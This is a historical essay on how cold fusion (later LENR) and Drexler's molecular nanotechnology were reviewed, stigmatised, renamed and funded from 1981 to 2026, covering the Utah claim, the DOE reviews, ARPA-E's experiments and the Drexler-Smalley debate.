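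At Caltech, the chemist Nathan Lewis and the physicists Charles Barnes and Steven Koonin repeated the experiments and looked for the mistakes behind other groups' positive results. They presented their findings at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May. Fleischmann and Pons had not stirred their cells, so a thermometer in a hot spot could have indicated heat that the cell had not produced. They also had not reported the obvious control, the same experiment in ordinary water. Critics also suggested that a cell might store chemical energy during its long quiet periods and release it in a burst. Koonin told the meeting that physicists were suffering from "the incompetence and perhaps delusions of Drs. Pons and Fleischmann" (Krivit 2006, *The Cold Fusion Story*).

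Goodstein thought this session effectively ended cold fusion as mainstream science. Messinger and colleagues reply that he gives his Caltech friends too much credit. In October the National Science Foundation and the power-industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute brought sceptics and advocates together in Washington. The physicist Edward Teller urged them to continue for the sake of pure science. The two co-chairs said that equipment faults or human error could not explain the results.

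### The government's review and *Nature*

The University of Utah had meanwhile looked for a powerful patron. Its president, Chase Peterson, thought Congress might provide $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute. One congressman persuaded a subcommittee to move $5 million from magnetic fusion to cold fusion, but the full committee refused.

The energy secretary had asked for an expert review in April. By July the panel had drafted a report concluding that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive" and did not justify special programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. In Greco's summary of the review, 13 of 18 experiments reported no excess heat. Most of the positive results came from open cells, where recombination is a problem.

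The Energy Research Advisory Board's final report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), appeared in November. The panel opposed special funding and research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It also wrote that room-temperature fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century. Norman Ramsey, a co-chairman who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble he had drafted. The preamble conceded that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim, because advocates could discount any failed experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons".

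*Nature* was harsher. Its editor, John Maddox, began with what he called "robust scepticism" and criticised the missing details and controls. In *End of cold fusion in sight*, he complained that five years of secrecy might have kept away the sceptical colleagues who usually point out pitfalls. A year after the announcement, the associate editor David Lindley wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have finished cold fusion sooner. He cited Lord Kelvin on the age of the Sun and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy as models of confident dismissal, but Messinger and colleagues point out that both men were wrong.

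*Nature* had reasons to be defensive. Nine months before the Utah announcement, it had published results that seemed to support homeopathy, and many scientists had criticised it. Fleischmann and Pons were also difficult to deal with, withdrawing the paper they had submitted to the journal and then accusing it of sensationalism. Still, the objections about stirring, controls and missing neutrons were strong enough without mockery, and the mockery mainly made it harder for anyone to come back later with better data.

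Eminent supporters did not protect the field as they had protected SETI in 1982. The Nobel-winning physicist Julian Schwinger submitted a proposed mechanism for cold fusion to *Physical Review Letters* in August 1989, and resigned from the American Physical Society over the referees' contempt. Sagan's signatories had vouched for a search whose methods most astronomers already accepted, whereas Schwinger was asking physicists to take seriously an effect that most of them thought recent experiments had failed to find.

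### The dispute over replication

Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the failed experiments of 1989 were not replications, because nobody had a full protocol to follow. Fleischmann and Pons's short April paper omitted or only vaguely described how they prepared the palladium, loaded it with deuterium and calibrated the cells. The MIT physicist Peter Hagelstein recalls that Fleischmann and Pons claimed excess heat from only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes, while MIT's well-known negative test used one electrode.

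If that success rate was right, a laboratory testing one electrode would miss a real effect 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and a laboratory testing ten would still miss it between a tenth and a third of the time. Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion experimenter, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one attempt at an exact engineering copy. The team that made it, led by Georges Lonchampt, reported in 1996 that it had seen the effect, with little or no excess heat at low temperatures and up to 150 per cent at boiling.

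Messinger and colleagues are participants in this dispute. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to an MIT team that ARPA-E funds to work on LENR, and Price has publicly defended the field since 2015. They disclose this, and call their January 2026 history "partial" in both senses. Their main charge against the 1989 panel, that it ignored the harm of wrongly dismissing a new energy source, depends on Price's wider argument about risk. Their point about protocols is fair even without that argument. Failing to reproduce an experiment from press reports and a sketchy paper is weak evidence that the experiment never worked.

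But the people making the claim were to blame for the missing protocol. Goodstein contrasted cold fusion with high-temperature superconductivity, announced three years earlier. Once its discoverers published the recipe, any competent scientist could make a sample and see it work. He also thought cold fusion's advocates reversed scientific logic by treating every positive result as proof and every negative one as a sign of incompetence. Occasional measurement errors would look just like an effect that appears in a minority of cells for reasons nobody can state.

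The replication dispute also does not explain the missing radiation. Even in cells that seemed to produce heat, investigators did not find nearly enough fusion products to account for it. *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that four American and Canadian scientists who later reviewed the Utah work found some evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it. An exact replication might therefore have confirmed Fleischmann and Pons's measurements without showing that their explanation was correct.

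### Research without critics

Cold fusion still received some funding. Toyota's subsidiary Technova built Fleischmann and Pons a laboratory in Nice, and Japan's trade ministry committed $30 million over four years to what it called "new hydrogen energy". About 250 scientists attended the field's fourth international conference, on Maui in December 1993, but the meeting lacked critics.

Goodstein could see this because he had friends on both sides. One was the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi, who had detected bursts of neutrons from titanium and deuterium gas in April 1989. His agency, ENEA, had gone four months without funding. It presented him to the press with two ministers, and parliament approved its money within days. Like a good experimenter, Scaramuzzi then bought one of the best neutron detectors available and installed it under a mountain, where rock blocks most background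 radiation. He also built a cell that averaged the temperature throughout the liquid, which dealt with the hot-spot objection. He still got positive results, but only sporadically.

American and Japanese groups on Maui thought they had found why only some experiments produced excess heat. Palladium easily absorbs only 0.6 or 0.7 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The groups reported that excess heat never appeared below a ratio of 0.85 and almost always appeared above it. Scaramuzzi explained this to the physicists at the University of Rome, who listened politely but were sorry that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

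Criticism had also faded inside the field. Some groups at the conference had reported excess heat from ordinary water, where deuterium fusion should be impossible. This was awkward for Scaramuzzi, whose own group used ordinary water as its control. Either those groups had made mistakes, or the heat did not come from deuterium fusion. Scaramuzzi said only that the results "have not been consolidated", whereas in a healthy field someone would have tried to refute them.

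Goodstein did not believe in cold fusion. He found the theoretical case against it convincing, but he trusted Scaramuzzi and thought the Japanese data looked impressive. He wrote that the experiments needed examination by "accomplished rivals intent on proving them wrong". A reputation trap had driven away the people who could have confirmed or disproved the 0.85 threshold.

Two decades later, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory were still trying to find out why some cells worked. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) reported that after about eight years of work, fewer than 6 per cent of their electrochemical experiments had reproduced the excess heat. At that rate, a newcomer would need to run about 50 cells to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

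### The second review, 2004

In 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the Department of Energy to look at the field again. By then it had perhaps several hundred people worldwide, according to Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion*. The researchers submitted a paper setting out their best evidence, which nine scientists reviewed in writing. They also chose six research groups to speak to another nine scientists for a day in August 2004.

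The Department of Energy (2004) asked all 18 reviewers about the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies. Two-thirds of those who answered did not find it conclusive, one found it convincing and the rest were "somewhat convinced", according to the passage quoted in *DoE publishes review of cold fusion*. It is surprising that about a third were at least somewhat convinced, since many physicists regarded the subject as pseudoscience.

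The review was a limited success for the advocates. They had chosen the evidence the reviewers heard, and most reviewers still thought it inconclusive. The excess power was typically a few per cent of the power supplied, small enough that a calibration error could explain it. The advocates now said that the reaction produced helium-4, but they had found it in only five of 16 cells with excess heat, at levels close to those in air and laboratory equipment. The department said that calorimeters had improved a good deal since 1989 but that the reviewers' conclusions were much the same as those reached then.

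No reviewer recommended a federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals. As with the astronomers' praise of SETI, this recommendation did not oblige anyone to provide funding, and researchers later complained that money was as hard to get as before.

The reaction to a 2009 CBS programme showed how little the review had changed. CBS sent the physicist Rob Duncan, an expert in measuring energy, to a laboratory in Israel, and he returned convinced that the excess heat was "quite real". An Ivy League professor telephoned to tell him off and refused to go through the data. The physicist Robert Park mocked the programme in a column collected in *The Bob Park Cold Fusion Archive*. He wrote that McKubre, who also appeared, "says he does get heat – except when he doesn't". Park was rude, but he was right that after 20 years of work researchers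 still could not produce the heat reliably.

### A field with many names

By this time many researchers preferred the term "low-energy nuclear reactions", or LENR, partly because of cold fusion's reputation. Some groups had also begun to report that elements in their electrodes changed into other elements, and Ziehm and Miley explain in *On the detection of alpha emission from a low-voltage DC deuterium discharge* (2024) that deuterium fusion had come to seem too narrow a description. "Condensed matter nuclear science", a term in use since 2002, is broader still and covers any effect that a solid might have on a nuclear process.

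Others dropped the word "nuclear". Japan used "new hydrogen energy", and later the European Union used "hydrogen-metal energy" and the Japanese company Clean Planet used "quantum hydrogen energy". Some NASA researchers write of "lattice confinement fusion", which sounds like a branch of conventional fusion research. When ARPA-E adopted "LENR", it wanted a term that did not commit it to any cause for the reported anomalies, according to *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025).

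These names made the subject easier to discuss with funders, but people soon recognised it as cold fusion. News reports still explain LENR by adding that it used to be called cold fusion. *New Scientist* reported in 2016 that investors were putting substantial sums into the field without using the old name, and in the same issue ran an editorial headlined "Cold fusion is better left out in the cold". The new names also widened the claim to include transmuted elements, which are no easier to believe than deuterium fusion. Critics of the original claim had no reason to find a longer list of anomalies more persuasive.

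### Google, the European Union and ARPA-E

Help from a famous company did more for cold fusion's credibility. In 2015 Google began funding a confidential re-examination of the subject, after two of its engineers had concluded that existing renewable energy would not be enough to deal with climate change. It paid for about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers, many of them new to the field. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), said he had not known enough about cold fusion to have an opinion.

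Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence for cold fusion. They wrote that scepticism remained justified, but they thought the dismissal of 1989 might have been premature because they had struggled greatly to create the conditions that advocates considered necessary. Messinger and colleagues object that Google's teams, too, described their experiments as replications without having the original protocols. That is true, but if 30 well-funded and open-minded researchers could not find out what to replicate, the advocates had not supplied a testable recipe in 30 years.

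Google's null result nevertheless improved the field's reputation. In 2020 the EU funded two LENR projects, HERMES with almost €4 million and CleanHME with €5.7 million. The public description of HERMES used the old name "cold fusion", described the subject as controversial, and mentioned that Google had been funding experiments, although Google's researchers had reported finding nothing a year earlier. The Japanese boiler manufacturer Miura also mentioned Google when it announced a partnership with Clean Planet in 2021. Google had given them no new evidence, so both could cite only its interest. CleanHME's description avoided the words "cold fusion" and used a new name.

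Google's example apparently influenced ARPA-E as well. After its 2021 workshop, the agency called for proposals, offering about $10 million for projects of up to 30 months, and in February 2023 it chose eight projects. In the press release reproduced in ISCMNS's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR*, ARPA-E's director, Evelyn Wang, asked whether the area showed promise, or "can we conclusively show that it does not?" By comparison, ARPA-E committed $135 million to conventional fusion in April 2026 (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization*, 2026).

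The agency wanted a *reference experiment*, the field's term for a protocol that different laboratories can follow and that produces a clear nuclear signal each time. It asked applicants to prioritise radiation over heat as evidence. Heat is indirect evidence, since many ordinary processes produce it and a calorimeter can drift. A neutron or proton with the right energy points to a specific nuclear reaction, and physicists know how to measure the background.

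ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) show how far the emphasis had moved away from excess heat. MIT received the largest grant, $2 million, to look for neutrons and unusual isotopes from metals loaded with hydrogen gas and stimulated by lasers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received $1.5 million to measure nuclear reactions at very low energies. Grants to the University of Michigan and a Texas Tech team that Duncan leads paid for detectors and materials analysis that the other teams could use, so that enthusiasts would not have to check their own signals. Only a second Michigan project, worth $1.1 million, was designed to test claims of excess heat.

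This answered the physicists' old objection, but it also changed the question. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed a great deal of heat, which later advocates described as coming with almost no radiation. Anyone who believes that description could say that neutrons are the wrong thing to look for.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Berlinguette's group published its own candidate for a reference experiment in *Nature* in August 2025. A Canadian foundation and Canadian research agencies funded the work. The apparatus, a small particle accelerator called the Thunderbird Reactor, drives deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. Once the fusion rate levelled off, the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell on the other side, which pushed in more deuterium. The fusion rate, measured by counting neutrons, rose by an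 average of 15 per cent, according to UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025).

Physicists have known since 1934 that a beam of deuterium ions can cause fusion in a solid target. The new result was that electrochemistry could increase the fusion rate, probably by giving the beam more deuterium to hit. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that the reactor produces less than a ten-billionth of the energy it consumes.

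In December 2025 Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues reported a stranger result from ARPA-E's Berkeley project in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. They used a similar arrangement with much slower ions. Fusion rates normally fall exponentially as the beam's energy drops. Electrons in a metal make this fall slightly less steep by partly screening the charge of the nuclei, as if each collision had some extra energy. The team estimated this extra energy at 0.8 kiloelectronvolts (keV) in palladium under the beam alone and 1.7 keV with electrochemical loading. But below 2.5 keV the fusion rate stopped falling, which ordinary screening does not explain. At the lowest energy, 0.25 keV, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times that predicted for bare nuclei.

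| | Utah, 1989 | UBC, August 2025 | Berkeley and UC Davis, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the nuclei fuse | Electrolysis alone | Ion beam, with electrolysis adding fuel | Slower ion beam, with electrolysis adding fuel |
| Main evidence | Heat | Neutrons | Protons and neutrons |
| Reported effect | More heat than chemistry could explain | 15 per cent more fusion than with the beam alone | Far more fusion than theory predicts at low energies |
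| Useful energy | Yes, according to the claim | No | No |

The factor of 10¹⁸ is less impressive than it sounds, because the predicted rate is so close to zero that even a few stray counts would produce an enormous ratio. Karahadian and colleagues suggest that screening may vary with depth in the foil, or that an unknown nuclear resonance may be at work. If other laboratories find the same plateau, it will be a real discovery about fusion in metals. In a test closer to the Utah experiment, the team ran the electrolysis without the beam, and the proton signal dropped to background. They did not measure heat, so this doesn't directly refute Fleischmann and Pons, but it gives no sign of the fusion that was supposed to have produced their heat.

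Advocates and critics interpret these results very differently. Messinger and colleagues treat the Berkeley work as an early sign that ARPA-E's approach has succeeded, and think it highly probable that the gatekeepers of 1989 rejected interesting science. The science writer and former *Nature* editor Philip Ball welcomes the UBC experiment but calls it nothing like the original. He writes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that it does not show there was any truth in the Utah claim. Berlinguette's group comes close to agreeing. In UBC's *35 years after the original claim of "cold fusion"* (2025), it presents the reactor as a reference experiment for the narrower claim that electrochemistry can change fusion rates, and says the result does not imply a path to energy production.

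Ball is right about the 1989 claim, though Messinger and colleagues may also be right that the stigma delayed useful research on how metals affect fusion. The term "LENR" covers both subjects, so a sound experiment with an ion beam can improve the reputation of claims about heat that it never tested. The field's reputation has improved. *Nature* publishes related work, the preprint server arXiv accepts papers it once refused, and government agencies pay for experiments. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) was offering companies a licence for a method that uses alpha particles to trigger fusion in metals, partly as a source of neutrons that users can turn on and off.

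Claims of excess heat have continued separately. *Measurement of radiant spectrum for excess heat generation in NiCu and Ni* (2025) describes "large excess heat" from thin metal films in hydrogen gas, and notes that researchers rarely see neutrons or gamma rays. Clean Planet, which wants to sell boilers based on similar materials, won a billion yen (about $6.8 million) from Tokyo's government in 2025. A working boiler that outsiders could test would answer sceptics faster than any argument about the 1989 replications, but neither Clean Planet nor anyone else had released one when Messinger and colleagues wrote their history.

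## Nanotechnology: how a funded field left its founder out, 1981 to 2026

Cold fusion researchers gave up their field's name because it put funders off, whereas "nanotechnology" attracted funders, and people fought over what it meant. Eric Drexler had popularised the word as a name for his proposed molecular machines, but by 2003 many of the scientists who stood to receive government money for nanotechnology wanted nothing to do with him.

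### Machines that build with molecules

Drexler was at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory when he published his first paper on the subject. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the fact that living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, follows genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. He proposed to copy this machinery and then improve on it in three steps:

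1. Design new proteins that fold into predictable shapes, and get bacteria to make them.
2. Combine the proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions, so that they react only where the designer wants.
3. Use those machines to build a second generation from stiffer materials, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures, and so make a much wider range of things.

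The first step looked hard because chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers did not need to. Evolution did not select proteins for predictable folding, but a designer could. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, a designer would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. By 1988 he could point to a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch, although they still could not predict natural folds in general.

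He also answered worries about mistakes by arguing that a machine can check its own work. If it gets one step in a thousand wrong and its inspection misses one error in a thousand, only about one step in a million contains an uncaught error. Some cells copy DNA far more accurately, with roughly one error in 10¹¹ steps.

Drexler expected the technology to produce computers with at least 10¹⁵ working elements in a cubic centimetre. He also thought that molecular machines could map frozen tissue, including brains, layer by layer and repair the freezing damage. This gave advocates of cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, a scientific argument, and it probably didn't help his reputation among chemists.

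In 1986 he took the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation*, where he called his machine an assembler. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his description of assemblers as devices able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an assembler would resemble an industrial robot but would hold reactive molecules and control exactly where and when they reacted. In the book's foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky listed what might follow, including better spacecraft, devices that travel through the capillaries to repair cells, an end to ageing, and intelligent machines.

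*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, was a technical book about factories that would fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry the parts, the smallest devices would join molecules, and larger devices would assemble the results into products big enough to hold. Drexler expected these factories to be enormously productive because their parts would be so small. A part a million times smaller travels a millionth of the distance, so at the same speed it can repeat its motion a million times as often. A factory of such parts could therefore make a million times as much for its weight.

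Drexler called his work "exploratory engineering", which the historian Patrick McCray, in *The Once & Future Nano King*, explains as designing things that obey the laws of physics and chemistry but that nobody can build yet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out the principles of space rockets in much the same way in 1903. The method can show that a machine would work if built, but not how to build it. Chemists, who usually judge an idea by testing it in a laboratory, therefore had little to test.

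### Grey goo and the Foresight Institute

Drexler warned about assemblers from the start. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build copies of itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make another, a single machine would become about 68 billion in ten hours. The worst case would be a machine that could operate outdoors on ordinary matter, since it might spread like a bacterium and consume everything alive. *Engines of Creation* called this the "gray goo problem". *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes the book's warning that self-copying assemblers and artificial intelligence "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

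Drexler thought someone would develop assemblers sooner or later, and that the risk of abuse made it urgent for the United States and its allies to develop them first. He therefore used the danger as a reason to fund the research rather than stop it. This was awkward for scientists who wanted funding but did not want the field associated with danger.

He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for such technologies. It attracted enthusiastic followers, some of whom also belonged to the circles where people first worried about AI risk. Its 1997 conference, at a hotel in Palo Alto, drew 325 enthusiasts. The keynote speaker was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the previous year's Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules.

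Pescovitz interviewed Smalley for the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Smalley called his hosts "a fan club", obsessed with an idea and doing what they could about it, "and, well, God love 'em!" He said that chemists had at first taken them for a lunatic fringe, but that younger chemists were starting to ask whether they could build what the enthusiasts described. Smalley had been something of a fan himself, and later wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. *Apostolic Succession*, by the anthropologist Chris Toumey (2005), repeats a report that Smalley used to give copies of Drexler's books to influential people at Rice.

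### How the word changed its meaning

While Drexler was writing about assemblers, other people were learning to handle atoms. In 1980 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM filed a patent for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a very sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that flows between them. It can show single atoms and move them. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also of IBM, reported in 1990 that they had used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. Meanwhile, chemists were making fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, and engineers were shrinking circuits.

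"Nanotechnology" was a convenient name for all of this. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining, but most people knew it from Drexler. The US government came to define it by size, as the manipulation of matter between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), without reference to machines that build things. *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) describes a workshop that year at which the roboticist Ari Requicha complained that this definition included thin films, which he thought nobody should call nanotechnology, and excluded the placing of individual atoms.

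Some scientists adopted the name reluctantly. Stan Williams told Toumey that he had called his group at Hewlett-Packard "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the associations of "nanotechnology", and had given in only once the public was using the word everywhere. He said he had spent a huge amount of energy over about 15 years distancing himself from Drexler. Journalists also distinguished scientists from futurists. MIT Technology Review assured readers that Smalley's predictions were "no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'", citing his Nobel Prize and his new $33 million research centre.

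President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes it as a way of coordinating research that federal agencies fund; the initiative itself does not award grants. This suited chemists, physicists and materials scientists, who already knew how to get money from those agencies, but not a proposal that belonged to no established discipline. Requicha told the 2005 workshop that the initiative's funding panels were "extremely conservative" and that people with riskier ideas had to go to the military research agency DARPA.

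Three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating machines in an essay for *Wired*. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* took up the theme in 2002. Drexler later claimed that Joy's essay had frightened the initiative's leaders into telling the public that molecular manufacturing was impossible. The leaders did have a motive, and Smalley openly said such fears should not hold up the initiative. But Smalley had told Pescovitz his main technical objections in 1997, more than two years before Joy's essay, so he did not invent them to calm the public.

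### A founder with a Nobel Prize

Clinton announced the initiative at Caltech, where he paid tribute to Richard Feynman, the university's most famous physicist. In a talk there on 29 December 1959, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Feynman had imagined printing an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, arranging atoms one by one, and running a billion tiny factories at once. The initiative's brochure also presented him as a pioneer. Feynman had a Nobel Prize and great charm, and he had died in 1988, so there was no risk of him alarming people about grey goo.

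Toumey examined whether the lecture had started nanotechnology by counting how often scientific papers cited it. He found three citations in the 1960s and four in the 1970s, and 1992 was the first year with at least ten. He then wrote to the people behind the field's most important instruments. Binnig said he had never read the lecture. Rohrer said that neither he nor Binnig had heard of it until their microscope was widely accepted. Eigler greatly admired the lecture and had read it long before he moved his xenon atoms, but he said it had not influenced the technical side of his work.

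Citation counts from that period are unreliable, as Toumey admits, and scientists may forget what influenced them. But both kinds of evidence support his conclusion that nanotechnology developed independently of the lecture, and that people became interested in the lecture afterwards.

Drexler deserves much of the credit for reviving Feynman's lecture. He came across a mention of it in *Physics Today* while looking up references for his 1981 paper, and he put Feynman's name at the beginning of the paper. The Foresight Institute reprinted the lecture in 1992. When Toumey asked Feynman's son Carl whether any scientist had gone into nanotechnology because of the lecture, Carl replied, "I don't think so, except for Drexler."

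Drexler had used Feynman's standing to give his proposal credibility, but he couldn't control how others used it. Feynman's lecture contains so many ideas that almost anyone who works on small things can claim descent from it. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, traced the field back to "a Nobel Laureate physicist" two years before Clinton did, and officials could tell the same story without mentioning Drexler.

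### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001, in an article titled *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle is a question about how soon Drexler's tiny robots will arrive, followed by "The simple answer is never." A reader, Finney (2001), copied out the main argument for a mailing list.

Smalley began with the fact that the bond between two atoms depends on all the other atoms nearby. A robot that puts one atom in place must therefore control its neighbours as well, and he assumed that it would need a separate finger for each. In his 1997 interview he had said that some 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, so with 20 atoms there are 60 motions to control. But the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and the fingers are also made of atoms, so they can't all fit. This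 is the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the finger holding it, so the robot cannot let go.

Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters, two of them Smalley's. Drexler wrote that none of the assemblers he had proposed had fingers of this kind. They would handle reactive molecules rather than single atoms, and the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry without fingers.

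This answers the objection as Smalley stated it. Drexler had been describing enzyme-like machines since 1981, and Smalley had recognised the same solution in 1997, when he told Pescovitz that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it." Fingers also don't always stick. Eigler moved his xenon atoms using the weak attraction between them and the needle. But xenon hardly bonds to anything, and a machine that builds with carbon or silicon has to make and break strong bonds.

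In his reply, Smalley accepted the use of enzymes but asked where they would work. He said that enzymes need water and cannot make anything unstable in it. He argued that biology has produced no silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, and that without such materials an assembler could hardly build a laser or a computer. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley said, chemists had missed it for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

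Drexler answered that his factories would use what he called machine-phase chemistry, with no enzymes or roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. Molecules must meet to react, so good positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, and chemical groups built in next to the reaction site could do some of what water does in a cell. He expected such a machine, given suitable ingredients, to complete about a million steps a second. If a particular reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different ingredients or make something else.

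Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but said that they would usually react in the wrong way. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read 30 school essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half took self-replicating robots for granted, and most of the students who wrote those were deeply worried.

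The Foresight Institute treated Smalley's remarks about enzymes as a concession, and in a sense they were, because he had gone from saying that assemblers were impossible to asking how they would work. But the length of the list was a serious question for the third step of the 1981 plan, in which machines that depend on water build machines that do not. Smalley overstated how far enzymes depend on water. The National Research Council later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings. It also cited an experiment from 2000 in which researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. But that was one slow reaction, and for a factory Drexler needed a large set of reactions that worked almost every time. His evidence for them came from theory and computer models.

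### The study that Congress dropped

Both men said they wanted the public to have accurate information, and in 2003 Congress came close to commissioning a study that could have provided some. Christine Peterson suggested at a hearing that April that the technical community should study what nanotechnology could achieve, according to a House Science Committee summary. The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* that reached the full House on 6 May included a "study on molecular manufacturing". The reviewers were to seek a consensus on whether it was feasible and, if it was, estimate how long it would take and recommend a research programme. The House passed the bill the next day by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

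President George W. Bush signed the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), on 3 December, two days after the Drexler-Smalley letters appeared in print. It gave the existing initiative a basis in statute and authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The House bill had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was possible, but the final law ordered one on "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as water molecules do in a snowflake. Manufacturers had already been using it for a long time.

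The New Atlantis, a journal that wanted the original study restored, reported in early 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a nanotechnology trade group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove it. The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, nevertheless mocked the idea of a plot as a fantasy of "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" and people in their mothers' basements. Unlike phrenology's opponents in Edinburgh, who had tested its claims, the alliance was trying to prevent a test.

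Congress did keep a study of "responsible development", which was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. It asked for advice on how to control such machines, but not on whether anyone could build them. Drexler was not there when Bush signed the law. McCray describes a photograph of the signing in which a venture capitalist, an advocate for nanotechnology businesses, a senator and a Nobel laureate stand behind Bush.

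### What the National Research Council concluded

The study went to a National Research Council committee, which held a workshop in Washington in February 2005. Two officials, one from the initiative's coordination office and one from the White House, advised the committee to keep to a narrow set of subjects. According to Keiper, the members refused. Committee member Alan Goldstein said that if they could not look at molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!" Another member, Peter Diamandis, who had set up a prize for private spaceflight, compared the "stigma" of advanced nanotechnology with the one that space tourism had just escaped. Diamandis advised the Foresight Institute, and Keiper was managing editor of The New Atlantis, so neither was neutral. But the committee's published report confirms that it chose to address the broader question.

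It dealt quickly with the question in the law. Molecular self-assembly is feasible for materials and fairly simple devices, because people already do it. Its serious weakness for anything complicated is that nothing corrects mistakes. If each part has one chance in a thousand of going wrong, about 37 per cent of products with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with 10,000 parts will be. Complex manufacturing therefore needs some way to guide the parts or reject bad ones, as cells do and Drexler's machines were supposed to.

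A National Research Council committee found that Drexler's arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science but lacked experiments to support many of the main ideas. It said that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such a system could be calculated but "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Computer models could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and the committee did not think the arguments amounted to a research plan. It placed the work in a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis" that included Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, which later reached space, and recent studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

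The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. The Foresight Institute presented this as favourably as it could in its headline, *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The committee gave the theory a fair hearing, and a kinder one than cold fusion had received in 2004, but its recommendation, like the advice given then, did not require any agency to pay for the experiments.

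### Who took what from whom

Drexler and his supporters believe that other people took his term, "nanotechnology", and the money it attracted. In a 2004 article quoted by Toumey, he wrote that excitement about Feynman's vision had tempted specialists "to relabel their nanoscale research as nanotechnology". In his view, leaders of the field then discarded the original idea. The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's version. In the House debate on the bill, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas had looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", and the White House website described making parts atom by atom. This language fit Drexler's version better than it fit the products nanotechnology had delivered by then, which included stain-resistant trousers.

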